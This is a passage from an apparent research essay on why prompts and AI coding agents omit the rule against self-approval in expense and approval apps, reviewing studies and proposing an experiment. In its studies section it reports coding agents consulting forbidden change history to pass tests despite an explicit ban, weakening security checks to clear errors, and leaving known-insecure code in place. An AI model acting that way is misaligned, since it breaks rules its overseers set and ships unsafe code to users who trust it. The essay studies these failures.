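Ten prompts can't establish how common the omission is. They aren't a random sample, because a search engine picked them, three come from one company, and most are marketing pages. Even in a random sample of ten, finding none that state the rule would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with about 26 percent of all such prompts stating it, since 0.74^10 is roughly 0.05. The prompts people type at work may state the rule more often, because the writers know their own company's policy, or less often, because they are probably shorter. The count does show that someone who copies a published prompt can't assume the rule is in it.

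Budibase's example also shows that a rule missing from a prompt may exist elsewhere. Its agent must consult the company's refund policy, a separate document, and must not invent policy rules. If that document bars self-approval, the agent can find the rule there.

The searches also found a specification that does state the rule. The *Expense Approval Workflow Blueprint* bars employees from approving their own expenses "regardless of their role". It repeats the ban as a condition for moving an expense from submitted to approved, and defines the error message for users who try to approve their own. The format may have helped, because it has a place for the conditions on each status change and another for errors. But a place for restrictions isn't always enough. The framework behind imagine.bo's prompts has a section called "Edge Behaviors", which in the expense prompt covers who can view claims,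 export data and change approval settings, but not self-approval. The blueprint also has a gap, since authorized users can edit an approved expense until an accountant posts it.

### A rule that seems too obvious to state

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it, call a requirement tacit when the people who hold it don't state it, often because they take it for granted. The rule against self-approval is probably tacit. Mr. SharePoint, a site about Microsoft's workplace software, gives a prompt for an app in which employees "submit vacation requests to their managers". Most readers will picture two people. Someone who asks a colleague to have the boss approve a trip doesn't add that the boss must be somebody else.

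A prompt that relies on this understanding is underspecified, meaning that programs with different behavior all satisfy it. The writer is unlikely to notice by rereading the prompt, because to them the word "approval" already contains the second person. For the same reason, general advice to be explicit may not help much. ServiceNow recommends that users put any explicit security requirements in their first prompt, but a tacit requirement is one that the writer hasn't yet made explicit even to themselves. (Whether a model supplies the missing rule unasked is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

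RapidDev's Lovable tutorial doesn't fit well with the explanation that the rule seems too obvious to mention, because it lists self-approval as a pitfall. RapidDev seems to have known that builders miss the rule, yet left it out of the prompt. The V0 tutorial from the same month also omits the rule and doesn't list self-approval as a pitfall, although its approval page lists every pending claim in the manager's department. Its published `approveExpense` function looks up the logged-in user and marks the claim approved without checking that user's role or who submitted the claim. Database rules could still block the update, but the prompt describes only who may see which claims.

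Interviews with prompt writers could show whether they took the rule for granted or had no rule in mind. When asked whether Ben may approve his own claim, a writer who answers "of course not" took the rule for granted, while one who has to think about it probably had no rule to leave out.

### Prohibitions, and whose misuse they anticipate

People usually request features by listing what users can do, such as employees submitting claims and managers approving them. The rule against self-approval is a prohibition, so it has no screen or button of its own and is easy to leave off the list.

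That can't be the whole explanation, because these prompts contain plenty of prohibitions. ToolJet's prompt requires the app to prevent double submission. In imagine.bo's library, clients can't see each other's data and freelancers' customers can't edit an invoice amount. The self-approval rule is unusual because owning a record takes a right away. Elsewhere in the library, ownership gives people access. Employees see their own expense history, sales reps edit their own leads, and students open the lessons they have paid for. A writer who asks what people may do with their own records will keep finding permissions, and could easily grant another one for approvals.

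The security instructions also focus on who can read data. RapidDev's HR prompt cites an audit that found 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps exposing data, and includes instructions meant to prevent the same mistake. A follow-up prompt has Lovable test the app with three accounts in two companies, checking among other things that an employee can't open another company's documents. The test doesn't include an attempt to approve one's own leave, even though the original prompt lets an HR administrator update leave requests without excluding their own.

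Requirements engineers have a technique for finding missing prohibitions. A use case describes somebody using a feature as intended. A misuse case describes somebody abusing it, and the engineer then adds whatever requirement would stop them. For the expense service, one might read:

```
Feature:      A manager approves an expense claim.
Misuser:      Ben, a manager.
Misuse:       Ben files a claim for a trip he never took, payable to
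              himself, then opens the pending list and approves it.
Requirement:  Nobody may approve a claim that they submitted
              or that pays them.
```

Bubble's guide comes close to this when it recommends automatic fraud flags for duplicate receipts, round numbers, unusual spending, claims filed on weekends or holidays, and repeated claims just under a limit, such as ten meals at $74 when the limit is $75. All five concern the person who files the claim, and the guide relies on someone else to review the flagged claims. It has no flag for a claim whose submitter and approver are the same person, which would be easier to detect than most of the others. Writing misuse cases would not have helped Bubble much if they covered only misuse by employees, so someone has to write one for the manager too.

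### Roles written as if they were people

The wording of the prompts and product pages more clearly supports another explanation, that their writers treat each role as though a different person held it. In one of ServiceNow's security examples, requesters can view only their own requests, while fulfillers can view and edit all requests, so a fulfiller who submits a request can also edit it. Softr, another app builder, gives the example of an Approve button that appears only for users with "Manager" status, which is the role check from Ben's case applied to what the screen shows. In its advice on building expense apps, Base44 suggests that "roles can separate submitters from approvers", but that works only if nobody holds both roles, and Ben has to hold both.

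RapidDev's Lovable tutorial does cover whether the same person can be both an employee and a manager, in its list of frequently asked questions. RapidDev answers yes and explains which pages such a person should see. It treats the overlap as a matter of what to display, and doesn't mention the pitfall it described earlier in the tutorial.

The answer does prevent most self-approval, because each manager's profile names that manager's own manager and the approval page lists only claims from people who report to the current user. Ben's claim therefore appears in his boss's queue, not his own. Prompts that route items along reporting lines can avoid most self-approvals without stating the rule, at least while everyone uses the approval page as intended.

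The protection doesn't cover the head of the company, whose manager field is empty. If somebody enters the head's own ID there so that the head's claims can be routed, the system sends them to the head's own queue.

It also fails when routing follows something other than the reporting line. In *How to build a purchase approval workflow*, the sample request is an 18,400 software renewal that needs approval from the vice president of design and then from finance. If the vice president files the request herself, the same rule sends it to her for the first approval. The prompts also give every approver a deputy, who takes over when a request has waited too long, so deputies can end up approving their own requests. Flowhouse's setup questions allow a group chat as the approver, and the requester may well belong to that chat.

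### Who tries the app, and who owns the control

People building an app alone often start with a single account. RapidDev's HR tutorial makes whoever creates a company its HR administrator. It suggests adding invitations when the builder wants employees beyond their own account, and approval notifications once there are at least two employees. Until a second person joins, every leave request is the builder's own, so a ban on self-approval would keep them from seeing the approval step work.

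The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because none of the publishers describes in detail how it tried out its approval feature. The Lovable expense tutorial requires separate manager and employee accounts before the build begins, but these reveal the gap only if someone files a claim as the manager and then tries to approve it. ToolJet wrote its prompt after several passes at building the app, to gather the requirements that had emerged. The prompt covers policy limits, receipts and the reopening of returned claims, so ToolJet evidently learned a good deal from trying the app, but the prompt doesn't ban self-approval.

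Another possibility is that finance and audit staff would include the rule, but other people write the prompts. The sample offers no good test of this. *How to build a purchase approval workflow* is for people who run finance operations or procurement, and assumes they already know what needs sign-off, at what thresholds and from whom. The prompts it gives them omit the rule, but those prompts were supplied by Helix, a software company, and accountants writing their own might do better. Taskade's *Build an Approval Matrix AI Prompt* is also meant for finance, legal and procurement teams. Its advice to test normal, exception, rejection and overdue paths before launch doesn't mention requests that are sent for approval to the person who made them. A fairer test would give accountants and programmers the same task and compare what they write.

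When these publishers do consider auditors, they mostly focus on records. ServiceNow's governance example for expense approvals adds only audit logging for status changes. Lovable says its ready-made template, *Expense Approvals*, keeps a full trail of who submitted and approved each claim. In its prompts, Helix asks for a log that nobody can edit, with a copy of the request as it stood at each decision. Ben's approval of his own purchase would appear in that log, but someone would have to check, and the money would probably be gone by then. Helix also asks for a list of everything approved outside the normal rules, but Ben's purchase wouldn't be on it because the prompts never make self-approval a breach of those rules.

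Some companies may also want to let one person handle a request alone. In an example from AppMaster (2025), a support agent can approve refunds under $25 with a short reason, a team lead approves those up to $100, and finance or an operations manager approves anything larger. If the agent also enters the request, the smallest refunds involve only one employee. That may be sensible when a second person's time costs more than the occasional bad refund. RapidDev's V0 prompt goes further by having the database automatically approve claims within a set limit.

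Both of those exemptions include an amount or refer to a set limit. None of the ten prompts lets a manager approve his own claims up to any amount, so it seems more likely that most of them omit the rule by oversight than by choice. A company that wants to let Ben approve his own taxi fares should write that into the prompt with a limit, so that later maintainers don't have to guess whether the missing check was a mistake.

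## What models build when the rule is not stated

A language model could add a check against self-approval even when the prompt doesn't mention one. The rule probably appears in its training data, since even publishers who leave it out of their prompts sometimes warn about self-approval elsewhere. But web searches found no study that measures how often generated code lets people approve their own items. The closest evidence comes from research on whether AI agents follow requirements that nobody stated or tested, and from security audits of applications the agents have written.

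### Requirements that no test checks

Researchers usually grade coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) by running a fixed set of tests on their code. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what those tests miss. They took 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, by models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each attempt, an auditing agent split the task description into requirements, looked for ones the code might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second agent agreed that the description required the tested behavior. By this standard, 1,545 attempts (34.4 percent) violated their task's requirements. The share ranged from 7.6 percent on one benchmark to 53.6 percent on another, which had only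 28 passing attempts.

Anyone can rerun these tests, but a language model decided what each description required, so the percentages depend partly on its reading.

One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of each album's image files. The description explicitly required a new database column for them. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program's album record but never created the column, so the server couldn't store what it collected. The attempt still passed because the benchmark's only graded test checked whether the program found the image's file name when it scanned a folder. An approval feature that lets Ana approve her own claim can likewise pass if its only test has Ana submit a claim and Ben approve it.

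In an appendix, Yao and colleagues suggest why agents might skip a requirement they recognize. Rewards based on tests give no credit for behavior the tests don't cover, and the software that runs agents often instructs them to make minimal changes. They did not measure this effect. For approvals, it would mean that a model in training earns the same reward whether or not its code compares the approver with the submitter. The check could even lower the reward, because code that includes it would fail if the test's author, for convenience, used one administrator account to submit and approve.

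The 34.4 percent includes requirements that the description stated outright, like Navidrome's column, so it is not a failure rate for unstated rules. Yao and colleagues classify unstated requirements by how many models skip them. If at most half of the models skip a requirement, they treat it as something a reader could infer and count the failure against the code. If more than half skip it, they call the description ambiguous and don't count the failure against the code. In one benchmark, 29 of 113 tasks had at least one requirement classed as ambiguous.

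If most models left out the ban on self-approval, this method would count the omission as a fault in the prompt. That may be fair for comparing models, but it does not help a company whose managers can approve payments to themselves. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their ambiguous category may include clear requirements that many models skip.

### Rules missing from the instructions or buried in old code

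*AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines unstated rules directly, although it tests agents at work rather than code they have written. The agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and change business records through software tools. A language model derived rules from the agents' instructions, the descriptions of their tools and general knowledge of each business. The researchers then ran simulated customers against the agents to see which rules the agents would break.

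Manual review of the conversations confirmed that the agents broke 89 rules when running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. The instructions and tool descriptions did not state 45 of the 89 rules and 44 of the 121.

In one case, a customer, Alice, asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. Its instructions require it to identify the customer, and the tool requires a reservation number, but nothing requires the customer to own the reservation. The missing rule is a relational check, like the one in Ben's case. Of the cases where an agent acted on someone else's record, 8 of 9 on DeepSeek and 9 of 10 on Qwen involved unstated rules.

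These counts are not frequencies. Most of the 89 appeared after Quan and colleagues gave the simulated customers strategies that make mistakes more likely, such as agreeing to a change before the agent has listed its details. When the customers simply stated their requests and answered questions, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 of the 504 rules tested. Ben doesn't need a strategy like this, because he only has to press Approve.

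Alice should not have been able to change a record that wasn't hers, but Ben's claim is his own. A model that has learned to let users act only on their own records could therefore apply this ownership rule consistently and still let Ben approve his claim.

In the remaining 44 violations on DeepSeek and 77 on Qwen, the agents broke rules that they had in writing. They ignored some of these rules and misapplied others.

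Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, gave an agent old code that already contained the rules. The code came from a shopping mall management system written in Visual Basic 6 and in use for more than two decades. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the Opus 4.6 model, rewrote 12 of the system's features in C#, with one attempt at each and no human corrections. The engineer who maintains the old system listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations in it and checked which of them the new version reproduced.

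The agent reproduced 70 percent of the items overall, but only 47 percent in the two most complex features. Of the 100 items it got wrong, Alves and colleagues classified six as bad implementations and the other 94 as missing, in whole or in part. The agent generally kept rules that were explicit in the old code, such as validation methods, but tended to drop those that took effect through optional parameters, configuration values or conditions in a form. One of the lost rules, which prevented users from deleting certain codes, depended on a variable that the program loaded from the database at startup.

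The purchase-request feature lost an approval step. In the old system, if a company had turned on approval levels, a new request stayed pending until the responsible users approved it, and the software could email them. The new version saves the request and its items but never notifies an approver, so it creates the request whether or not those users approve it. The paper does not indicate whether the old system stopped people from approving their own requests.

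In another feature, the agent wrote a check that a mobile device's serial number is unique, but put it in a separate endpoint that neither the create nor the update function calls. The engineer counted this as a failure, but a second reviewer counted it as a success. An expense service could likewise contain a correct `can_approve` function that its approve endpoint never calls. Someone who searched the code for the rule would find the function and might not check whether the endpoint uses it.

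The migration results are only weak evidence about what agents do with a short prompt for a new app. They come from one system, with one attempt per feature. What Alves and colleagues call implicit rules were also somewhere in the old code, while a rule that the prompt omits may be nowhere in the project. An agent that overlooks a rule in 12,000 lines of old code might still prevent managers from approving their own expenses in a new app, because that rule is general business practice.

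### Access control in applications that agents wrote

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the largest of these studies to look at new apps. Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and letting an AI agent build it, with little human review. The researchers collected 9,041 GitHub projects in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90 percent of both the commits and the lines of code. They picked 200 at random to audit from the 984 that were running as public websites.

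Two AI agents audited each application under two sets of security instructions, for four audits in total. Another agent then tried to exploit what the audits had found, and two authors checked every remaining candidate by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0 percent). The largest category was broken access control, which covers missing or incomplete checks on what a user may see or do. It accounted for 339 vulnerabilities, mostly in server-side code, and affected 64.0 percent of the applications.

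Deng and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight causes. The table gives the five that could most easily lead to self-approval. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | How it might happen in an expense service |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules: the code breaks a rule that the request didn't state | 658 (55.5%) | The prompt omits the ban on self-approval, and so does the approve endpoint |
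| Demo-oriented design: the agent builds something that only has to look finished | 174 (14.7%) | Any logged-in user can approve, so that visitors can try the app |
| Incomplete change propagation: a protection reaches only part of the code | 110 (9.3%) | The approve endpoint has the check, but an older endpoint for approving many claims at once doesn't |
| Function-fix side effects: the agent clears an error by weakening a control | 100 (8.4%) | A builder reports that Approve doesn't work, and the agent removes the check |
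| Forgotten obligations: temporary code goes live | 50 (4.2%) | The app launches with the comment "TODO: block self-approval" |

The problem in the fourth row is a particular risk for approval features. Someone who builds an app with a single account, as readers of RapidDev's HR tutorial do at first, will submit a test request and then try to approve it. If the agent has blocked self-approval, the builder sees an error and may well ask the agent to fix it. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent had responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with the credentials written into the code.

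The 55.5 percent figure for hidden rules is uncertain because the researchers assigned causes by reading the code, its comments and its change history, which rarely include what the user typed. They say they could identify insecure instructions only when the project preserved them. Some of the 658 may therefore come from requests that stated the rule or asked for something unsafe.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the requests themselves. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature without mentioning the security requirement. They tested three versions of GPT-5.6, named Luna, Terra and Sol from weakest to strongest. Twenty-two of the cases involved hidden rules, and each model ran each case three times. Luna reintroduced the vulnerability in 27 of these 66 runs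 (40.9 percent), and Terra and Sol each did so in 16 (24.2 percent).

So the two stronger models met the unstated requirement about three-quarters of the time, even in projects where an earlier agent had not. That is better than the audit alone would suggest. But the rules in this group are ones that security guides repeat constantly, such as hashing passwords and validating input. Whether a manager may approve his own claim is a question of business policy, and models may be worse at supplying it. Sol also did no better than Terra, so a stronger model isn't certain to close the gap. (Changes to the prompt and added security instructions also affected the results, which the next section discusses.)

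Deng and colleagues ran each combination of model, project and prompt three times, and 22.0 percent of the combinations gave mixed results. One successful build is therefore poor evidence that the next build from the same prompt will include the check. In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a vulnerability, the agent acknowledged the risk but left the code insecure, often adding a warning or a comment. This fits the suggestion that agents may recognize a requirement and still skip it, though it doesn't show that test-based rewards are the reason.

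These percentages don't measure how often applications allow self-approval. The 91.0 percent figure includes applications with any exploitable flaw, and the 64.0 percent figure includes those with any kind of broken access control, even if they have no approval feature. The audits could also have missed self-approval, because an auditor has to know that a business forbids it before calling it a flaw. Among generated apps that have approvals, the share that allow self-approval could be well above or well below either number.

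### A bank with a "second authorized user"

ProjectDiscovery, a security company, built an app in which self-approval is a real possibility and published the prompts. *Inside the benchmark* (Chaddha and Cao) describes three applications the company generated with three AI coding tools: MedPortal, a patient portal; ClaimFlow, which handles insurance claims; and VaultBank, an online bank that Claude Code wrote using Sonnet 4.6. Each app took three prompts, and nobody corrected the results along the way. The company then ran four security tools on the apps and confirmed 74 flaws, 8 of them critical and 13 high in severity. VaultBank had 30 of the flaws, including 6 of the critical ones.

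One of VaultBank's critical flaws was in refunds. The prompt describes how customers dispute transactions and how compliance staff can reverse them, partially refund them or deny the dispute. The code adds the refund to the customer's balance without comparing it with the original payment. The testers asked for a refund of $999,999.99, and the balance went up by that amount. The prompt doesn't state a limit, but a careful reader would have inferred one, because a partial refund can't be larger than the payment.

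The same flaw may have involved self-approval. Chaddha and Cao write that a user who disputes a $10 transaction can get $10,000 back, but the request they show goes to the endpoint for reviewing disputes, a job meant for compliance staff. If customers could send that request, they could approve their own refunds. If only compliance officers could send it, the flaw is the missing limit on refunds, and it is unclear whether an officer could review her own dispute. The article doesn't say which account the testers used.

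Another VaultBank flaw, which the company rated high, closely resembles the missing check in the expense service. Branch managers could freeze and unfreeze customers' accounts at any branch. The endpoint checked that the user was a manager but never compared the manager's branch with the account's branch, although VaultBank stores both. The prompt lets managers "manage teller accounts for their branch" and freeze customer accounts, but it mentions the branch only for teller accounts. A person would probably assume that the branch limit applies to both powers, but the generated code enforced only the manager role, which the prompt stated explicitly.

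For transfers above a configurable threshold, the prompt did require "approval from a second authorized user", which is more explicit than any of the ten public prompts in the previous section. VaultBank's managers are also in Ben's position, because an earlier prompt gives them all the powers of tellers, who can initiate transfers, and lets them approve transactions over $10,000. An endpoint that checked only whether the approver was authorized would not enforce the requirement for a second user.

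Chaddha and Cao don't report whether the person who started a large transfer could also approve it. Their article describes only four of the 74 flaws in detail, so the omission doesn't show that the control worked. ProjectDiscovery has published the source code, so anyone can check by logging in as a manager, starting a transfer above the threshold and trying to approve it, though the result would apply to only one build.

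The scanner results need more caution, because ProjectDiscovery sells Neo, the tool that came out on top.

| Tool | Confirmed flaws found | False alarms | Critical and high flaws found, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | 66 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude Code | 41 | 24 | 13 |
| Invicti | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Snyk | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The company's own researchers decided which findings were valid. The 74 flaws are only those that at least one of the four tools found, so a self-approval flaw that all four missed would not lower any tool's score. Neo found four of the 74 in follow-up testing after the company had published its first results. The article doesn't mention follow-up testing of the other tools.

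The weak results for Snyk and Invicti are easier to believe. Snyk looks for risky patterns in source code, and Invicti sends test requests to a running application. Chaddha and Cao argue that such tools can't recognize a missing business rule because they don't know what the application is supposed to do. An approve endpoint without the comparison contains no suspicious line for Snyk to match. (Ways to search for the missing check come later.)

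### An experiment that would measure self-approval

The missing study would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would give coding agents several versions of the same request for an approval feature, build each version many times, and test whether a manager can approve his own item. For expenses, each version would describe employees who submit claims and managers who approve them, and three of the four would add a sentence:

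| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Silent | None |
| Overlap | Managers also submit their own expenses. |
| Second person | Each expense needs approval from a second authorized user. |
| Explicit rule | Nobody may approve an expense that they submitted or that pays them. |

The silent version measures how often models add the rule without being asked. The overlap version tests whether they omit it because they treat submitters and approvers as different people, as the writers of the public prompts seem to. The second-person version uses VaultBank's wording to test whether models treat "second" as a requirement. Failures with the explicit version would show how far a team can rely on a prompt alone. Each version should have several phrasings, so that the results don't depend on one sentence. The researchers should repeat all the tests for refunds, deployments and access requests, since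 public tutorials probably mention the rule more often for expenses.

The test needs two accounts, one for Ben and one for his boss, Carla, who may approve his claims. Ben submits two identical claims. He tries to approve the first, and Carla tries to approve the second. Carla's attempt is needed because an app with a broken approval feature would also refuse Ben. She has to be his boss because some apps send claims up the reporting line and would correctly refuse an unrelated manager.

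| Ben approves his own claim | Carla approves Ben's other claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Accepted | The app enforces the rule |
| Accepted | Accepted | The app allows self-approval |
| Accepted | Refused | The app allows self-approval and has another fault |
| Refused | Refused | Approval doesn't work, so the build reveals nothing about the rule |

The researchers should make Ben's attempt both through the page and by sending the request directly to the server, because some apps will hide the button from him but still accept the request. They should check the claim's status in the database after each attempt, since an app can display an error after saving the approval, or a success message without saving anything. Some apps may not let managers submit claims at all. This is static separation, and the researchers should count those apps separately.

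Finding the right endpoint in hundreds of apps with different designs would take a lot of work. It would be easier to start every run from the same small expense service, with logins, roles and a `submitted_by` field but no approve endpoint, and have the agent add one at a fixed address. One script could then test every build. However, the `submitted_by` field may remind the model of the rule, so a smaller set of apps built from scratch would be a useful comparison.

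Because identical runs can give different results, each version must be run many times. If the silent prompt led to self-approval in half of all builds and another version cut that to a quarter, the researchers would need about 60 builds of each to have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If none of 60 builds allowed self-approval, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 5 percent. Testing four versions on four workflows, with 60 builds of each combination, would take 960 builds per model. That number is realistic, since Deng and colleagues carried out 1,680 runs in their replay experiment and judged the results by hand.

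The study should include the newest models, and someone should repeat it as new ones come out. Agents running older models wrote most of the code in the studies above, and the most recent results on code generation are for GPT-5.6. Since Terra and Luna differed by almost 17 percentage points on hidden rules, a team may learn little about one model from another's self-approval rate.

The researchers should also keep the agents' transcripts and note whether an agent mentions self-approval, asks the user about it or leaves a comment in the code. In a separate session, they could ask the same model whether managers should be able to approve their own expenses. If it answers no but keeps building apps that allow it, the model can state the rule but isn't applying it, so a general instruction to check for conflicts of interest might be enough. If it answers that this depends on the company, which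 is defensible, the prompt has to include the company's policy.

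## Stating the rule in prompts and project instructions

If a coding agent will build the approval feature, the easiest fix is to state the missing rule in the request. One sentence covers most of it: "Nobody may approve an expense that they submitted or that pays them." A longer version also specifies details that the agent would otherwise have to guess.

### Three ways to ask for manager approval

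The shortest request, "Add manager approval," specifies only who may approve claims, not whether they may approve their own. The endpoint that let Ben approve his own $900 claim fully satisfies this request.

That endpoint arguably also satisfies the request "Add secure manager approval", because it requires a login, checks the role on the server and refuses claims that are no longer pending. An agent might respond to the word "secure" by adding protection against forged requests or a log of every decision. Those measures help against outsiders, but Ben is a legitimate user with the right role, and the request still includes no rule about who must not approve.

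A full request for the expense service could read:

```text
Add manager approval to the expense service.

RULE
Nobody may approve a claim if they submitted it, if it pays them, or if
they changed its amount, payee or receipt. This applies to every role,
including managers, finance staff and administrators. Two logins with
the same employee_id count as the same person. If someone approves as a
delegate, the rule applies to both the delegate and the person they act for.

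PATHS
Enforce the rule on the server, on every path that can set a claim to
approved: the approve endpoint, bulk approval, general edit endpoints,
imports, links in emails, admin pages and background jobs. Hiding the
Approve button is not enough. Never approve a claim automatically. If
nobody is eligible to approve a claim, leave it pending.

EDITS
Record who changes the amount, payee or receipt. If any of these change
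after approval, clear the approval and return the claim to pending.

ERROR
Refuse with HTTP status 403 and the error code SELF_APPROVAL. Leave
status, approved_by and approved_at unchanged.

TEST
Ben and Carla are managers. Ben submits a claim payable to himself. Ben's
attempt to approve it must return SELF_APPROVAL and leave the claim
pending. Carla's attempt must then succeed. Test Ben's attempt on every
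path listed above that exists. Then remove the check, confirm that the
tests of Ben's attempts fail, restore the check and run all the tests
again. Show me the results of both runs.

If existing code or an existing test conflicts with the rule, stop and
ask me. Do not weaken the rule to make an error go away.
```

The separate error code matters because the endpoint already returns 403 to anyone who isn't a manager. A test that checks only for 403 would pass if its author forgot to give Ben the manager role. Removing the check on purpose shows whether the test can detect its absence. The last line covers the case where a builder tries the feature with one account, gets an error and asks the agent to fix it.

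This version still has gaps. The expense table has no `employee_id` and no record of who edited a claim, so the agent has to add both, and someone at the company has to supply the employee numbers. The request doesn't specify what happens when someone edits a claim after the company has paid it, and it can't prevent collusion. For refunds, deployments and access requests, the first sentence of the rule needs a different list of people.

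### Asking for security in general

*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer version of the instruction "make it secure". Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, built six small web applications, including a blog, a shop and an admin dashboard. It built each one twice, once from a prompt that described only the features and once from the same prompt with a section of security requirements added. That section was the same for all six applications.

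Andročec used scanners and manual tests to confirm 75 flaws, 51 in the applications built from the plain prompts and 24 in the others. The plain versions had both critical flaws and all 11 high-severity ones. Some of the 75 came from a shared server configuration that neither prompt covered, but those appear equally in both groups and don't affect the difference of 27.

Each prompt produced only one build, from one model, and Andročec alone judged which findings were real and how serious they were. The versions with the security section had fewer flaws in all six pairs. If the section made no difference, that would happen at most about once in 64 tries, so the direction of the result is probably not luck. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a second round of builds could give quite different counts.

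The added section has little bearing on self-approval. Its closest requirement is to authorize access to each resource per user and deny access by default. Ben might still be able to approve the claim under that rule, because the claim is his own.

Deng and colleagues tried much shorter additions in their replay experiment, again without naming the missing security requirement. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw, across all 70 cases and in the 22 that depended on an unstated rule.

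| Change to the request or the agent | All cases | Unstated rules |
|---|---|---|
| None (short, non-expert request) | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Ask for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Give the agent a security-hardening skill, a reusable file of instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Write a detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |

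Adding three words about production to the prompt cut failures on unstated rules from 16 of 66 runs to 4, so they are worth including in almost any request. Asking for a review did not reduce these failures, possibly because an agent that checks its work against the request won't notice a rule the request leaves out.

The detailed prompt did worst, and Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' transcripts that technical detail led the agent to follow the specification more literally and use less of its own judgment about security. RapidDev's long prompts have this kind of detail, specifying the database permissions but omitting the ban on self-approval. A team that writes a long specification therefore has more reason to include the rule than one that writes a single line.

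The phrase about production also helped when the original agent had weakened a control to clear an error. The flaw still came back in about a quarter of the runs, 7 of 27 instead of 13.

### Naming the type of weakness

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, went further and gave agents a hint about the flaw to avoid. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 200 tasks from open-source Python projects in which programmers had written a feature with a security flaw and later fixed the flaw. For each task, the researchers removed the feature, had an agent write it again from a description, and ran both the project's ordinary tests and the tests that came with the security fix.

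The agent framework SWE-Agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61.0 percent of the tasks, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were both working and secure. Every prompt ended with a general reminder to pay attention to security, so these results show roughly how well an instruction like "add secure manager approval" worked on hard tasks with a 2025 model.

Naming the exact type of weakness in each task left the secure share at 10.5 percent and reduced working solutions to 56.0 percent. The hints made some insecure solutions secure, but other solutions stopped working, including some that had been secure, and the two effects canceled out. The revised ICML 2026 version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* has 186 tasks and similar results, with 57 percent of solutions working and 11.8 percent secure. In their conference slides, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that hints reduced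 the share of working solutions by up to 7 percentage points and raised the secure share by about 3.

A type of weakness is much vaguer than a rule, though. In one task, the agent had to write a password-checking function for Django, a web framework. Its version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, and the faster response could help an attacker work out which usernames exist. A hint would name that type of weakness, but the agent would still have to find where it arises and how to prevent it. For expenses, the equivalent hint would be "avoid incorrect authorization", and an agent could respond by adding another role check.

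Newer models do better on these tasks. Endor Labs, a security company that sells tools for coding agents, runs agents on SusVibes and publishes the scores. Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, reported a best secure score of 17.3 percent in April and concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. By the end of May, the top score on the company's leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, was 24.0 percent. In September, Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reported 37.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

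Compagna's conclusion therefore no longer holds, although changes in scoring may explain part of the rise. The score listed for a March run of GPT-5.4 went from 17.3 percent in the April article to 21.8 percent on the later leaderboard. The gap between working and secure code is also still large. Told only to follow security best practices, Fable 5.1 wrote 156 solutions that passed the ordinary tests, but only 67 of them were secure.

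### Whether agents follow a rule they have in writing

Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. The projects in SusVibes include their change history, which contains the original fix, and the instructions forbid agents to look there. Compagna reports that SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 still used the history in 163 of 200 tasks. A more forcefully worded ban didn't stop the agents, so the company began to detect such cases and exclude them from the scores. Breaking that ban helped an agent pass the tests, whereas leaving out the self-approval check normally brings no such advantage.

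*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules, such as running a verification step after a change or leaving no generated cache files behind. The models complied in 72.1 to 85.9 percent of the cases where a rule applied, and in 66.1 to 78.6 percent of cases for rules that go against what models usually do unprompted. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed about one time in seven overall and one time in five on those rules.

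The exact percentages depend on the grader. A language model helped decide 86.8 percent of the verdicts, and a different model agreed with it on only 62.1 percent of a sample of 116. But all 12 tested models also did worse on the harder rules in the part of the data that programs could check without a language model.

The written rule requires little change in models' behavior if they usually add the self-approval check unprompted, but it belongs to the harder group if they usually omit it. The silent prompt in the experiment proposed earlier would show which they do.

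None of these experiments reports results for a business rule like the ban on self-approval, so we can only infer how well stating one would work. A specific rule will probably work better than a general request because the agent doesn't have to discover the risk, the rule translates into a comparison of stored fields, and a test can show whether the comparison works. The customer-service agents described earlier broke dozens of written business rules, but they had to apply those rules again in every conversation. A coding agent has to get the comparison right only once on each code path, and the program then applies it to every claim.

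The gains from general requests, however, may not extend to self-approval. A model asked for production-ready code can draw on plenty of published advice about passwords and input validation, but it may not treat self-approval as a security matter. Even when given a specific rule, it can add the check to the approve endpoint and miss bulk approval. Stating the rule probably works better than asking for "secure" code on the main path, but this is less certain for the other paths, so the full request lists them and requires a test for each.

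### Standing instructions for the project

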